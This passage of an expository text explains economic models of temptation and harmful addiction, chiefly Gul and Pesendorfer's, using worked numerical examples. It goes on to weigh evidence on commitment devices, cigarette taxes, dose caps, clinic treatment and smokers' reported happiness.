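A more serious problem arises if the person is already tempted when choosing the menu. In *Commitment and Self-Control* (Noor 2005), a smoker may want to rule out smoking tomorrow but be tempted today by the prospect of being able to smoke, so committing also takes self-control.

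Noor's person chooses the menu with the highest value of δW + γV. W is the menu's value under the usual formula, V is the temptation utility of its most tempting item, and γ measures how strongly tomorrow's temptations pull today. With δ = 0.9 and γ = 0.7, the two people in the lunch example would value tomorrow's menus as follows:

| Tomorrow's menu | Burger's temptation utility is 4 | Burger's temptation utility is 9 |
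|---|---|---|
| {salad} | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| {salad, burger} | 8.2 | 9.9 |

The person with the weaker temptation commits to salad, while the person with the stronger temptation keeps the burger available, even though commitment would help them more, as measured by their own commitment utility. An economist who interpreted the second person's choice as the 2001 theorem suggests would conclude that this person did not fear being tempted by the burger.

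The strongly tempted person would choose to commit if asked earlier. Two days ahead, δ² multiplies W and γ² multiplies V, so {salad} is worth 8.1 to them and {salad, burger} only 7.7. Because γ is below δ, the pull of the tempting menu fades faster with time than its drawbacks do.

In *Temptation and Revealed Preference*, Noor (2011) models choices over time when temptation also affects how a person ranks menus. He keeps a version of set betweenness, but only for the hypothetical ranking the person would make if free of temptation. Real choices need not match that ranking. From the choices over time, Noor infers a consistent view of what the person thinks they should choose, which may or may not measure their welfare.

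### Do people pay to remove a temptation?

Willingness to pay for a smaller menu measures how much a person wants to avoid temptation, but not what they expect to do. If a unit of utility in the lunch example is worth a dollar, the person who would resist the burger would pay up to $4 to remove it, and the person who would give in would pay up to $6. An experimenter could tell them apart by asking how much each would pay and then sometimes leaving the burger on the menu. The first person would eat the salad despite having offered to pay to remove the burger, which Strotz's model cannot explain.

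In 2002, Gul and Pesendorfer knew of few studies that looked for a preference for commitment. They cite work by Klaus Wertenbroch, who found that people buy tempting goods in smaller quantities even when larger quantities cost less per unit. A shopper who buys one packet of biscuits for $5, when a second would add only $3, may want to keep the extra packet out of the house, or may just have little room in the cupboard. Dan Ariely and Wertenbroch let students choose whether to set themselves deadlines for class assignments, and many did. This is stronger evidence, because a student who expected to work steadily would gain nothing from a deadline.

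Savings markets show little sign that people value commitment as highly as models imply they should. Noor cites model-based estimates by David Laibson, Andrea Repetto and Jeremy Tobacman that put the value of perfect financial commitment at 36 per cent of consumption at age twenty. Individual retirement accounts in the United States commit people to saving by penalising early withdrawals. When a 1986 reform removed the tax benefits for people with higher incomes, contributions fell by 62 per cent, although the penalties stayed the same. Accounts that offer commitment also pay returns similar to those on other savings, although people who valued commitment should accept lower returns.

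This evidence suggests that most contributors wanted the tax benefit more than the commitment. It is weaker evidence of how many people are tempted to overspend. People with higher incomes may have needed commitment less than others, and anyone might want access to their savings in an emergency. Dean (2022), in *Temptation and Self Control*, predicts that people will prefer commitment if they are tempted, sophisticated and certain about the future, but many savers are unsophisticated, uncertain about the future, or both.

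Addiction treatment fits Noor's explanation better. Disulfiram makes people ill if they drink even a little alcohol, so taking it in the morning removes much of the temptation to drink that day. Noor reports that the treatment has limited success mainly because patients who say they want it often fail to take it. The same is true of naltrexone, which blocks the effects of heroin and morphine. A patient who skips a dose may still fear the addictive drug but be tempted by the chance to use it later that day.

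Past use may have caused these patients' temptation, but the temptation utility v in the 2001 formula does not depend on how often a person has given in.

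## What makes a habit harmful in Gul and Pesendorfer's account?

In the 2001 formula, giving in today does nothing to tomorrow's temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer added that effect in *Harmful Addiction*, which they published in 2007. They repeat the formula in every period and multiply the temptation utility by a number that depends on past use:

W(s, z) = max [u(c, d) + σ(s)v(d) + δW(d, x)] − max σ(s)v(d̂)

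Here s is the amount of the drug the person used last period, and z is the menu they face now. Each item on the menu consists of an amount c of other goods, an amount d of the drug, and a menu x from which the person will choose next period. Both maxima are over the items in z. The hat marks the amount of the drug in the most tempting item, which may not be the item the person picks.

The term u(c, d) is the value of this period's consumption. The function v rises with d, so a larger dose is always more tempting. The factor σ(s), which is always positive, sets the strength of that temptation. The last term in the first bracket, δW(d, x), is the discounted value of facing the menu x next period. It depends on d because today's drug use becomes next period's s.

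As in the 2001 model, the person picks the item with the highest sum of commitment utility, now u + δW, and temptation utility. Self-control lowers the person's utility by σ(s)[v(d̂) − v(d)]. Past use affects only the size of σ.

### One budget, two pasts

Suppose a person has an income of 1 each year and can buy one unit of a drug for 0.3 or none. The person spends the rest on other goods, and u(c) = c. Let v(d) = d and δ = 0.9. The strength of temptation is σ(0) = 0.2 for someone who did not use the drug last year (a clean person) and σ(1) = 1.5 for someone who did (an addicted person).

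A clean person who abstains consumes 1 and bears a self-control cost of 0.2. That leaves 0.8 a year, which is worth 8 in total if it continues for ever. An addicted person who uses the drug consumes 0.7 of other goods and bears no self-control cost, since they are not resisting anything. Their total is 7. Entering next year clean is therefore worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 today, and entering it addicted is worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. With these figures, one can compare the options this year:

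| This year | Clean person | Addicted person |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain, with the drug available | 1 − 0.2 + 7.2 = 8.0 | 1 − 1.5 + 7.2 = 6.7 |
| Use the drug | 0.7 + 6.3 = 7.0 | 0.7 + 6.3 = 7.0 |
| Abstain, with the drug out of reach | 1 + 7.2 = 8.2 | 1 + 7.2 = 8.2 |

The clean person abstains and the addicted person uses the drug, every year from now on. If they had to commit in advance, both would choose to abstain, because abstaining has a commitment utility of 8.2 and using has one of 7.0. Only the addicted person acts differently from how they would have committed to act.

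Either person would get 10 from a commitment to abstain forever. Without it, the clean person gets 8, because resisting a drug they never take causes a disutility of 2. The addicted person gets 7, and the missing 3 is all money spent on the drug. Raising σ(1) from 1.5 to 5 would leave the addicted person's total at 7, because someone who always gives in has no disutility from resisting, and the formula has no separate term for the misery of a strong craving.

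Choices do not show that the difference between 8 and 7 is the damage done by the habit, because they do not reveal when utility arrives. Gul and Pesendorfer raised this objection against Becker and Murphy, and in their own proof they move any part of utility that depends only on past use into the period when the person took the drug. This can change the addicted person's total without changing any choice. The objection does not apply to comparing 7 with 10, because that comparison is between two menus for the same person with the same past.

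### Compulsive, more compulsive, addictive

Gul and Pesendorfer define a harmful addiction in three steps, the first of which defines when a person is compulsive in a single choice. Let D(s, z) be the items the person might choose from menu z after past use s, and let C(z) be the items in z with the highest commitment utility. The person is compulsive at z if D(s, z) contains an item that is not in C(z).

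This depends on the menu as well as on the past. If the price in the example were different, and the person expected it to stay at its new level for ever, they would behave as follows:

| Price of the drug | Clean person | Addicted person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Uses, compulsively | Uses, compulsively |
| 0.3 | Abstains | Uses, compulsively |
| 0.4 | Abstains | Abstains |

At a price of 0.1, even the clean person starts, because they lose 0.1 a year by buying the drug and would lose 0.2 a year by resisting it. They know that they will never stop, and they would still rather commit to abstaining. The addicted person at a price of 0.3 could also have started this way, when the drug was cheap and they did not expect the price to rise. They would carry on after it rose.

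The second step compares two pasts. A person is more compulsive after past A than after past B if they are compulsive after A at every menu where they are compulsive after B. In the table, the addicted person is compulsive at every price at which the clean person is. Gul and Pesendorfer compare this definition with the usual one for risk aversion, which ranks two people by the gambles they turn down, regardless of whether either is too cautious.

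The drug is addictive if higher past use always makes the person more compulsive and past use affects at least some of their preferences. This separates addiction from ordinary weakness of will. Suppose σ were 1.5 whatever the person did last year. They would use the drug compulsively every year, since a commitment to abstain this year would be worth 7.3, compared with 7.0 for using. But the drug would not be addictive, because past use would not affect their preferences.

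Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) point out in *A Theory of Addiction*, an early version of the paper, that someone can be compulsive and exercise self-control at the same time. For example, a smoker who would have committed to no cigarettes tonight, but is tempted to finish the packet, may smoke three.

Doctors usually define addiction by what happens in the body, or by comparing a person's consumption with what society finds acceptable. Gul and Pesendorfer compare the person only with themselves in other circumstances, and leave open whether addiction is a disease. Their definition therefore ignores how serious the consequences are. If eating biscuits yesterday makes a person more likely to eat them today against their own earlier wishes, biscuits are a harmful addiction for that person. A drug that shortens a person's life by ten years is not a harmful addiction if they would have committed to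 taking it.

### What σ measures

Gul and Pesendorfer's Proposition 1 relates these definitions to σ in the formula. A person is more compulsive after one past than after another exactly when σ is at least as high after the first. The drug is addictive exactly when σ never falls as past use rises and σ(1) is greater than σ(0).

To see why, suppose that a person with a low σ picks something they would not have committed to. That item has a lower commitment utility than the best one available, so they must have picked it because it is more tempting. A higher σ gives temptation more weight, so a person with a higher σ will not make the commitment choice either, although they may pick something even more tempting. Conversely, if σ is strictly higher after one past than after another, there is a menu from which the person chooses compulsively only after the past with the higher σ. The price of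 0.3 in the example produces such a menu.

In Gul and Pesendorfer's March 2005 draft, the first part of the proposition has a strict inequality, σ(s̄) > σ(s), but it should be weak, σ(s̄) ≥ σ(s). Under the definition, any past makes a person "more compulsive" than that same past does, because the two sets of menus are identical, yet σ(s) cannot be greater than itself. The draft's proof begins from the weak inequality, the second part of the proposition needs it, and Gul and Pesendorfer used weak inequalities in their corresponding 2001 result.

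A person's ranking of menus also determines δ exactly and σ up to a constant multiple. In the example, temptation is 7.5 times as strong after use as after abstinence in every version of the formula that represents the same person, so σ cannot fall with use in any of them. In Becker and Murphy's theory, by contrast, a change in the timing of utility could turn a harmful addiction into a beneficial one without changing any choices.

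### Why use leads to more use

According to Proposition 2, a person with a higher σ uses at least as much of the drug, whatever the menu. The proof takes two lines. Let d be what the person chooses when the strength of temptation is σ, and d̄ what they choose from the same menu when it is σ̄. Each choice must be at least as good as the other by the standard that produced it. Adding the two inequalities makes the commitment utilities cancel and leaves

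(σ̄ − σ)[v(d̄) − v(d)] ≥ 0

If σ̄ is higher than σ, the second bracket cannot be negative, and since v rises with the dose, d̄ is at least as large as d. (Here the draft allows σ̄ = σ where it needs a strict inequality. Someone who is indifferent between using and abstaining could do either, so two people with the same σ might make different choices.)

Psychologists call it reinforcement when past use of a good increases later use. An addictive good always reinforces its own use, but reinforcement alone does not make a good harmful. Becker and Murphy's smoker, for example, smokes more after having smoked more, but would never pay for a commitment to smoke less.

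Proposition 3 is about prices. It assumes that u depends only on other goods, so that a person who could commit would never touch the drug, and that σ rises at an increasing rate while u and v flatten out. If the person can choose any dose from 0 to 1 and picks one in between, the best dose satisfies

pₜu′(cₜ) = σ(dₜ₋₁)v′(dₜ) − δσ′(dₜ)[v(1) − v(dₜ₊₁)]

The left side is the value of the other goods that a little more of the drug would displace. The first term on the right is the immediate relief from temptation that the extra amount would bring, and the last term is the future harm. Using more today raises σ tomorrow, and the resulting harm is proportional to how far tomorrow's dose will fall short of the maximum.

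A higher price tomorrow lowers tomorrow's dose and so increases that shortfall. Suppose a smoker could smoke 20 cigarettes a day and expects to smoke 15 tomorrow, which leaves a shortfall in v of 2. If smoking a little more today adds 0.1 to tomorrow's σ, it adds 0.2 to tomorrow's self-control cost. If a higher price will cut tomorrow's smoking to 10 and raise the shortfall to 5, the same extra smoking today adds 0.5. The smoker therefore cuts down today. A slightly stronger temptation would not add to the self-control cost of someone who expects to smoke all 20 tomorrow, because they will not be resisting.

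In the yes-or-no example, an announcement has no such effect. Suppose the addicted person learns that the price will rise to 0.4 next year and stay there. They will quit when it does, but they still use the drug this year, because using now and quitting next year is worth 6.73, compared with 6.7 for quitting now. The smoker in the Becker–Murphy example quit as soon as they heard of the tax, since another year of smoking would have added to their habit stock. Here, only last year's use counts, so one more year makes quitting no harder. (Proposition 3 promises a fall only when doses can vary. At the limits of the range, it rules out no more than a rise.)

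Both theories predict that people will cut down before a price rise, so only a person's attitude to commitment can show whether they are following a plan or failing to keep one.

### Seven axioms for a temptation with a past

Two theorems about how a person ranks menus underlie the formula. The person has a separate ranking for each history s, which now lists everything they consumed in the last K periods. This period's consumption, b, covers both the drug and other goods, and sb is the history after adding b and dropping the oldest entry. The plan sz forces the person to consume s over K periods and then offers them the menu z. Items on a menu can be lotteries, which are written with Greek letters.

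The first four axioms are order, continuity, independence and set betweenness, which carry over from 2001 and apply after each history separately. (Independence now has to be assumed only for menus with one item.) The other three govern how the past matters:

5. *Separability.* {½(b, sz) + ½(b̂, sẑ)} ∼ {½(b, sẑ) + ½(b̂, sz)}.
6. *Stationarity.* {(b, x)} ≽ {(b, y)} after s exactly when x ≽ y after sb.
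7. *Indifference to timing.* {α(b, x) + (1 − α)(b, y)} ∼ {(b, αx + (1 − α)y)}.

The separability axiom concerns a coin toss that determines both what a person consumes now and which menu they face later. It requires that the person not care which consumption is paired with which menu. The person in the restaurant example did care, because this year's spending was still part of their habit next year. The axiom avoids that conflict by fixing consumption for K periods in between, long enough for today's consumption to drop out of the history.

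Stationarity adapts Koopmans's axiom to include habit, because the person makes the comparison that remains after removing b with b in their past. The axiom also keeps the person consistent over time, so an addict who would rather face next week's menu without the drug on it will still prefer that menu when next week comes. The seventh axiom requires a person to be indifferent between learning today and learning tomorrow which menu they will get.

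Theorem 1 adds a condition called regularity. After every history, there must be some menu that becomes better when it loses items and some menu that becomes worse. This excludes Becker and Murphy's planner, who never benefits from losing an option. If a person's rankings are regular and satisfy the seven axioms, then (leaving out the notation for lotteries) this formula represents them:

W(s, z) = max [u(s, b) + V(s, b, x) + δW(sb, x)] − max V(s, b̂, x̂)

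Conversely, for any continuous functions u and V and any δ between 0 and 1, exactly one W solves this equation, and the rankings it produces satisfy the axioms.

The proof first applies the 2001 theorem to each history, which gives a commitment utility and a temptation utility for each. Stationarity implies that, with today's consumption fixed, the commitment utility must rank tomorrow's menus as the person will rank them tomorrow. It must therefore equal a number that depends on today plus a positive multiple, δ, of tomorrow's W. Separability makes δ the same after every history. Continuity keeps δ below 1 because, if a person repeats the same consumption for n periods before facing one of two menus, the difference between the two plans must fade as n grows, which would not happen if δ were 1 or more.

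### From the general theorem to the model of addiction

Theorem 1 is too general for a theory of drugs. Both commitment utility and temptation utility can depend on several periods of past consumption, and anything on the menu can tempt, including future menus. Gul and Pesendorfer add three assumptions to get the formula at the start of this section.

- *Assumption I: only present consumption tempts.* Suppose a person would resist ν in order to have μ, and would also resist η in order to have μ. If ν and η offer the same consumption this period, then {μ, ν} ∼ {μ, η}, whatever they lead to later.
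- *Assumption N: only the drug tempts or forms a habit.* If two items contain the same amount of the drug, adding one to a menu that has the other never makes the menu worse, and both leave the person with the same tastes next period. If one item contains more of the drug and is worse as a commitment, adding it always makes the menu worse.
- *Assumption P: what counts as a temptation does not depend on the past.* If removing some items from a menu would make the person better off after one history, then removing some items from that menu would make them better off after every history.

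By Theorem 2, the addiction formula represents a person's rankings if and only if those rankings are regular and satisfy the seven axioms and these three assumptions. Assumption I removes the future menu x from temptation utility, which rules out Noor's smoker, who is tempted today by the prospect of being able to smoke tomorrow. Assumption N also removes other goods, so temptation utility depends only on the dose d.

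Assumption P is the most important. It requires an addict and a clean person to agree on which menus contain a temptation, even if they are not equally tempted. This makes the commitment utility the same after every history. In the example, both people value a year without the drug at 8.2 and a year of use at 7.0. They would rank any two fixed plans the same way, regardless of length or how much of the drug each involved. They disagree only about menus that leave a choice open, because resisting is harder for one of them.

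In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the tastes of the woman who accepted a cigarette at a party never reversed, although her behaviour did. Even on a day years later when she smokes ten cigarettes, she would have committed to smoking none if someone had asked her that morning. Her habit made cigarettes harder to refuse but no better by the standard she applies when committing, so we can use that standard to judge her smoking on both occasions.

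In most of the models covered so far, a habit changes how a person ranks fixed plans, as it did in the restaurant example. Assumption P excludes such habits. Gul and Pesendorfer therefore assume that people have a fixed standard, and their model does not cover anyone whose past has changed what they would commit to.

Assumption P also limits memory to one period. If drug use two years ago still affected the strength of temptation, a person's use last year would affect how hard next year's menu will be to handle, and therefore how they rank plans today that lead to that menu. The assumption does not allow the past to affect that ranking. So the state in Theorem 2 is only last period's drug use, whereas Theorem 1 allows earlier use to matter too.

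In this account, someone who has used the drug for thirty years and then goes a single period without it is in the same position as someone who has never tried it, which is hard to reconcile with relapse. If a period is a week, the habit is gone after a week without the drug, whereas in Zhou's survey about a third of a spending habit remained after a year. Making the periods longer does not help much, because the person makes only one decision per period. With five-year periods, they would decide whether to use the drug only once every five years.

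### If the past changes what people would commit to

Suppose the example stays the same, except that stopping is painful: a person who used the drug last year loses 4 units of utility if they abstain this year. A clean person still abstains, and would still prefer a commitment to permanent abstinence, worth 10, to a lifetime of use, worth 7. For an addicted person, permanent abstinence is now worth only 1 − 4 + 9 = 6, so a lifetime of use is better. Delaying the commitment by a year would raise its value only to 6.1, which is still less than 7.

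This person's drug use is not compulsive, because they would commit to it. Theorem 1 covers this case, since it lets u depend on s, but Assumption P fails. The two people no longer share a standard, and the woman with the cigarettes again has two opposite rankings. A heavy drinker violates the assumption less severely if they would commit to cutting down slowly, because stopping suddenly is dangerous, but after a sober month would commit to not drinking at all.

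Gul and Pesendorfer accept that, under their definition, someone who is unwilling to commit to using less, for any length of time and at any future date, is not an addict. They apply this to patients who stop taking naltrexone, who often say that it keeps them from getting high. Doctors see this as a failure to comply with treatment. Gul and Pesendorfer's account allows two explanations. A dose works for three days, which may be the wrong length for the commitment, or the patient may not want to commit at all, in which case nothing needs treating. That conclusion relies on Assumption I, which rules out Noor's explanation that patients who do want to quit are already tempted when they decide whether to take the dose.

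Past use can also turn a person against the drug. The 2001 version uses a weaker form of Assumption P, which requires only that a person's pasts can be ranked by how much they make the person want commitment. Gul and Pesendorfer then derive a formula with a second function of past use, π(s). The commitment utility becomes u − π(s)v + δW and the temptation utility becomes [π(s) + σ(s)]v. A higher π lowers the amount the person would order in advance, but it does not change what they take from a given menu today, because the two π terms cancel when they choose.

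In this version, a person is more compulsive after one past than after another exactly when both π and σ are at least as high. An addictive good can therefore widen the gap between what people consume and what they would choose in advance, with heavy smokers smoking more tonight and wanting fewer cigarettes for next week. Gul and Pesendorfer give the example of a party where a person would meet friends but could also get the drug. If someone without a habit is indifferent between going and staying at home, an addicted person stays at home because they would find the drug harder to resist and would think worse of themselves, or at least value the evening less, if they took it.

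A researcher could test Assumption P by giving free cigarettes this week to smokers chosen by lottery, and asking everyone in the lottery for a binding order for next week.

| What more smoking does | Smoking next week, if free to choose | Binding order for next week |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthens temptation only (2007 model) | Rises | Stays the same |
| Also turns the smoker against smoking (2001 version) | Rises | Falls |
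| Also makes stopping painful (allowed by Theorem 1) | Rises | Rises |

Data on ordinary purchases correspond to the middle column, where all three cases look alike.

### Exercise as the mirror image

A habit can also narrow the gap between what people do and what they would commit to. Gul and Pesendorfer describe a person who would commit to a certain amount of exercise each period but is tempted to skip it. The temptation is weaker if they exercised in the previous period. If d is the amount of exercise, u rises with d, v falls with d because doing less is more tempting, and σ falls with d because past exercise strengthens self-control.

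The earlier numbers also apply to this person. Suppose a year of exercise is worth 1 and a year without it is worth 0.7, and that resisting the temptation to skip exercise lowers the year's value by 0.2 after an active year and by 1.5 after an idle one. Someone who exercised last year keeps exercising and gets a total of 8, while someone who didn't stays idle and gets 7. Both would get 10 if they could commit to exercising forever.

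The two examples have the same structure. If one counts the exercise a person skips instead of the exercise they do, the good habit of exercising becomes a harmful addiction to idleness. Whether the habit is good or bad therefore depends on which activity one describes, but under either description the model implies that the person would commit to exercising and not to skipping it.

Charness and Gneezy paid students to go to the gym, and the students kept going more often after the payments stopped. This account fits that result, but so does the simpler explanation that the students had come to like exercise more. To tell the two explanations apart, one would have to ask whether the students still wanted help to make themselves go.

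People value commitment most after a bad habit has formed, but before a good one has. In the drug example, a year's commitment is worth 1.2 to the addicted person and only 0.2 to the clean one. With exercise, it is worth 1.2 to the person without the habit. Gul and Pesendorfer point to people who hire a personal trainer or join a gym for a year when they first take up exercise. The trainer is the better evidence because a trainer expects them to turn up, although beginners may also need someone to show them what to do. A year's membership may simply cost less per month, and it does not oblige anyone to go.

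## Do taxes, bans and treatment help the person with the habit?

In the drug example, the addicted person gets 7 and would get 10 by committing to abstain forever. Gul and Pesendorfer work out how the person would fare if a government taxed or banned the drug, or if a clinic kept it out of reach for a while.

### Why a tax does not help

Suppose the government adds a tax of 0.1 to the drug's price of 0.3 and refunds each person the tax they paid. At a price of 0.4, the addicted person quits, which is worth 6.7 to them while the drug is still available. The tax therefore leaves them 0.3 worse off.

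The person could have quit before the tax on the same terms, and chose not to. Proposition 4 generalizes this argument. Because the tax is refunded, anything a person buys under the tax was also affordable without it. The most tempting option, a full dose, is affordable in both cases, so the drug is just as hard to resist. The tax therefore gives the person no new plan and cannot make them better off.

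The abstract of Gul and Pesendorfer's published article says that taxes decrease welfare, but the proposition shows only that they do not increase it. In the example, a tax of 0.02 would change nothing, because the addicted person would keep using the drug and get the money back. In their 2004 draft, the government keeps the revenue, so the same tax would lower the user's total by 0.2.

The proposition applies only if people can still afford a full dose. A tax above 0.7 would raise the price of a unit above the person's income, so it would work as a ban. Gul and Pesendorfer assume that typical smokers can afford as many cigarettes as they could smoke, even with a moderate tax. This may not hold for heavy smokers on low incomes, for whom a tax can also limit the dose.

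### Limiting the dose

A ban removes the temptation, so the addicted person and the clean person both get 10, the same as from committing to abstain forever. The clean person gains 2 even though they never used the drug.

Proposition 5 extends this to partial limits. If a person would commit to using none of the drug, and the drug is addictive, then a lower cap on the dose always makes them better off. The person could keep their old plan but cut every dose above the new cap down to the cap, and spend the money saved on other goods. They would then consume at least as much of everything else, and their smaller doses would not make them more tempted next year. The gap between the dose they take and the largest one available would not grow either. This plan is better than the old one, and there may be an even better one.

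For example, suppose people can buy any fraction of a unit, and half a unit leaves a temptation of 0.85, midway between 0.2 and 1.5. Without a cap, both people would still choose all or nothing. A cap of half a unit would let the addicted person wean themselves off the drug:

| Policy | What the addicted person does | Value to the addicted person | Value to the clean person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Uses a full unit every year | 7.0 | 8.0 |
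| Tax of 0.1 | Quits at once | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Cap of half a unit | Uses half a unit this year, then quits | 8.7 | 9.0 |
| Ban | Quits at once | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Both conditions in the proposition matter. A ban on alcohol would take away a drink that someone values if they would commit to one glass of wine with dinner. Gul and Pesendorfer also describe a drug that is not addictive in their sense, for which a cap can hurt even a person who would commit to zero. A moderate dose of this drug keeps the temptation going, while abstaining or bingeing for one period makes it disappear, and a cap can rule out the binge.

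Suppose, for example, that the temptation is 4 after half a unit and practically zero after none or a full unit. Someone who used half a unit last year does best to binge once and then abstain, which is worth 0.7 + 9 = 9.7. If the government caps the dose at half a unit, they can no longer binge. Quitting at once is worth 8, because resisting even half a unit lowers this year's utility by 2. Using half a unit every year is worth 8.5, so under the cap they keep the habit permanently instead of bingeing once and quitting.

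### Why lower use is no proof of success

A cap can also increase use. The smoker in the earlier example expected to smoke 15 of a possible 20 cigarettes tomorrow. If the law limits everyone to 17 a day, the smoker will have fewer cigarettes to resist tomorrow. Smoking more today strengthens tomorrow's temptation, but this now does less harm, so the smoker smokes a little more today.

Under Proposition 6, tightening a cap raises current use if the person was already below it. This holds if the person can adjust the dose freely and the two conditions in Proposition 5 are met. The smoker is therefore better off despite smoking more.

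A referee suggested to Gul and Pesendorfer that the model could also describe a choice between drugs of different strengths, with harder drugs being more tempting, more expensive and more damaging to self-control. Banning the hardest drugs could then lead people to use harder drugs than before, among those still legal, because they would no longer fear being tempted by the hardest ones.

In this model, an official who judged policies by drug use alone could wrongly favor the tax and reject the cap. The tax of 0.1 reduces use but makes the addicted person worse off, while the cap of 17 cigarettes increases use but makes the smoker better off.

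### Going into treatment

In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, people can choose to commit to going without a drug by entering a clinic. Each year, a person decides whether to pay a fee to spend the next year in the clinic, where they cannot get the drug. Nobody can commit to more than one year at a time.

In the drug example, the addicted person would use the drug this year, spend next year in the clinic and come out clean, able to resist the drug for the rest of their life. With a fee of 0.5, this plan is worth 7.6, compared with 7 for continuing to use.

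Other people start using again after they leave the clinic. Proposition 7 shows that only three patterns are possible for someone who begins with no habit. If the fee is high, they never enter the clinic and their use never falls. If it is low, they enter after the first year and stay. If it is in between, their use rises every year until they spend a year in the clinic, and then the cycle repeats.

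A cycle of drug use and treatment can be the best plan because treatment is worth more as the habit gets worse. Suppose that using the drug lowers a year's value by 0.2 in the first year after treatment, by 0.3 in the second and by 0.4 in every later year, including both money and the effort of holding back. If the clinic's fee is 0.5 a year, the best plan is to use for two years and then spend one in the clinic. The clinic year lowers value by only 0.1 more than a third year of use would, and it makes the next two years better. With a fee of 0.1, the person would stay in the clinic permanently, and with a fee of 0.7, they would never enter.

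The person in a cycle foresees every relapse, so a relapse does not mean that the treatment failed. But in the model, only last period's use affects temptation, which makes brief treatment look more effective than it probably is.

According to Proposition 8, people use more just before they enter treatment. Someone who has booked a place in a clinic will face no temptation there, so they have less reason to hold back today. If a lower fee persuades a person to enter next year, their use this year will rise or stay the same.

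Lower fees still make people better off (Proposition 9), because they can keep to their old plan and spend the savings on other goods. But a subsidy cannot help them if the fee already covers the real cost of treatment and the same people pay for the subsidy through their taxes, because they were already buying as much treatment as was worth its cost to them. This leaves open whether richer taxpayers should pay for the treatment of people who can't afford it.

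### Do addicts want commitment?

All this assumes that people with a harmful habit want to be kept from the drug. In their 2004 draft, Gul and Pesendorfer point to people who enter rehabilitation voluntarily and to heroin and morphine users who choose to take naltrexone. They also mention drug companies' efforts to develop vaccines that would keep nicotine or cocaine from reaching the brain for many months. But people may also enter a clinic for medical care and companionship, and the work on vaccines shows only that drug companies expected to find customers.

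*Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* (Gruber and Mullainathan, 2002) cites evidence that smokers who are trying to quit often bet with others that they will succeed, or tell people they are quitting so that failure would be embarrassing. This is stronger evidence for the theory, because a bet makes smoking more expensive without making it easier to quit, so a planner in Becker and Murphy's model would have no reason to make one.

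Wanting to quit is weaker evidence. *Anti-Smoking Policies and Smoker Well-Being* (2015) cites official figures showing that around two-thirds of adult smokers in England say they would like to give up, but a planner who finds quitting too painful could say the same.

Naltrexone is a difficult case because most patients stop taking it. Gul and Pesendorfer note that the exceptions are highly motivated patients, such as health professionals and people on parole or probation. Many of them presumably risk losing their job or their freedom, so they may take the drug more because of that threat than because they want commitment.

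To learn whether the patients who stop are addicts by Gul and Pesendorfer's definition, a doctor would have to offer them commitments for later dates as well as today's tablet. If a patient refused the tablet but accepted a long-acting version starting next month, that would suggest that they want to quit but are tempted now.

Some people would refuse every such offer because stopping hurts too much. In the earlier example where quitting lowers utility by 4, a ban would make the person with the habit worse off by 1, while someone with the same tastes but no habit would gain 2. Even if we agree that the person with the habit is not an addict, the habit may still have harmed them, since their utility would have been 8 if they had never started.

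### What if the price affects the temptation?

The case against taxes relies on the assumption that only the drug itself tempts people, so a craving feels equally strong whether a packet costs $5 or $15. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that in their more general model, where temptation can also depend on other goods and on future options, a tax can make people better off.

Suppose the addicted person does notice the price while craving the drug, and the tax of 0.1 makes the drug a third easier to resist. Refusing it now lowers utility by 1 in the year they quit and by 0.13 in each later year. They quit, and their total utility is 7.8 instead of 6.7. The tax leaves them better off by 0.8, whereas it left them worse off by 0.3 when they didn't notice the price.

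Gul and Pesendorfer think evidence should decide between these versions and suggest looking at how people would vote. Addicts should seek commitment in both versions, but they should oppose higher taxes if only the drug tempts them and support the taxes if higher prices weaken temptation. Smokers who know they have present bias should also support the taxes, because a tax would help their future selves smoke less.

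In two polls from 2002, most smokers opposed higher cigarette taxes. One poll asked Connecticut voters about raising the state's cigarette tax by 61 cents a pack, to $1.11. Among smokers, 32 per cent were in favour and 66 per cent opposed, while among non-smokers 78 per cent were in favour and 19 per cent opposed. In the other, a national Gallup poll, 70 or 80 per cent of smokers opposed higher cigarette taxes, depending on how the government would use the money.

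These polls are evidence against the view that most smokers welcome a tax as help with self-control. Some of the 32 per cent in favour may have wanted only to reduce the state's budget deficit, as Gul and Pesendorfer point out. But the polls do little to support their theory over Becker and Murphy's, which also predicts opposition. Smokers who are unaware of their present bias would oppose the tax too. And Connecticut planned to spend the money mainly on reducing its deficit instead of returning it to smokers, so a smoker could have objected simply to paying more than their share.

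### Are smokers happier after a tax rise?

Gruber and Mullainathan tried to measure directly how cigarette taxes affect smokers. They combined records of these taxes, which states and provinces changed at different times, with surveys in which Americans (from 1973 to 1998) and Canadians (from 1985 to 1998) rated their happiness.

They used characteristics such as age, education and income to predict how likely each person was to smoke, then checked whether a tax rise changed the happiness of likely smokers relative to that of unlikely ones. They could not just compare smokers before and after the rise, because the tax makes some people quit, and those who still smoke afterwards are a different group.

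People likely to smoke were less often unhappy after cigarette taxes rose. In the United States, a tax increase of 10 cents a pack reduced the share who were unhappy by about 1.5 percentage points, or roughly a tenth. The effect in Canada was about a third as large. Controlling for other taxes, such as those on beer and petrol, made little difference.

Gul and Pesendorfer reply with an analogy. Suppose the government forced everyone to have a painful operation with a small benefit. People surveyed some time later would be happier, because the pain would be over and the benefit would remain, but their answers would not show that the operation had been worth the pain.

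The same thing happens in the drug example. If we take its yearly figures at face value, the addicted person gets 0.7 a year while using. After the tax of 0.1, they get −0.5 in the year they quit and 0.8 in every later year. A survey in any later year would show them happier than before the tax, although the tax has lowered their total from 7 to 6.7.

The analogy explains how smokers could be happier after a tax that harmed them, but it may not explain such a large effect. Gruber and Mullainathan estimate that the 10-cent rise cut smoking by about 6 per cent. Suppose that 6 per cent of smokers quit, and that about 15 per cent of them had been unhappy, the same share as among other smokers. Even if every unhappy quitter had become happy, the share of unhappy people would have fallen by only 0.9 points. Either the rest of the effect came from people who still smoked and were paying more for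 it, or the estimate is too high. The estimates also imply, implausibly, that cutting smoking by 60 per cent would eliminate unhappiness among American smokers.

### Prices and smoking bans in Europe

Newer evidence points the other way on taxes. Odermatt and Stutzer (2015), in *Smoking Bans, Cigarette Prices and Life Satisfaction*, used surveys of about 630,000 people in 40 European countries and regions between 1990 and 2011. Over this period, governments introduced bans on smoking in workplaces, bars and restaurants at different times, which made it possible to study bans and prices together. The theories make different predictions about smokers who struggle to quit:

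| Theory | Higher prices | Smoking bans |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and Murphy | Worse off | Worse off |
| Present bias that smokers know about | Better off | Better off |
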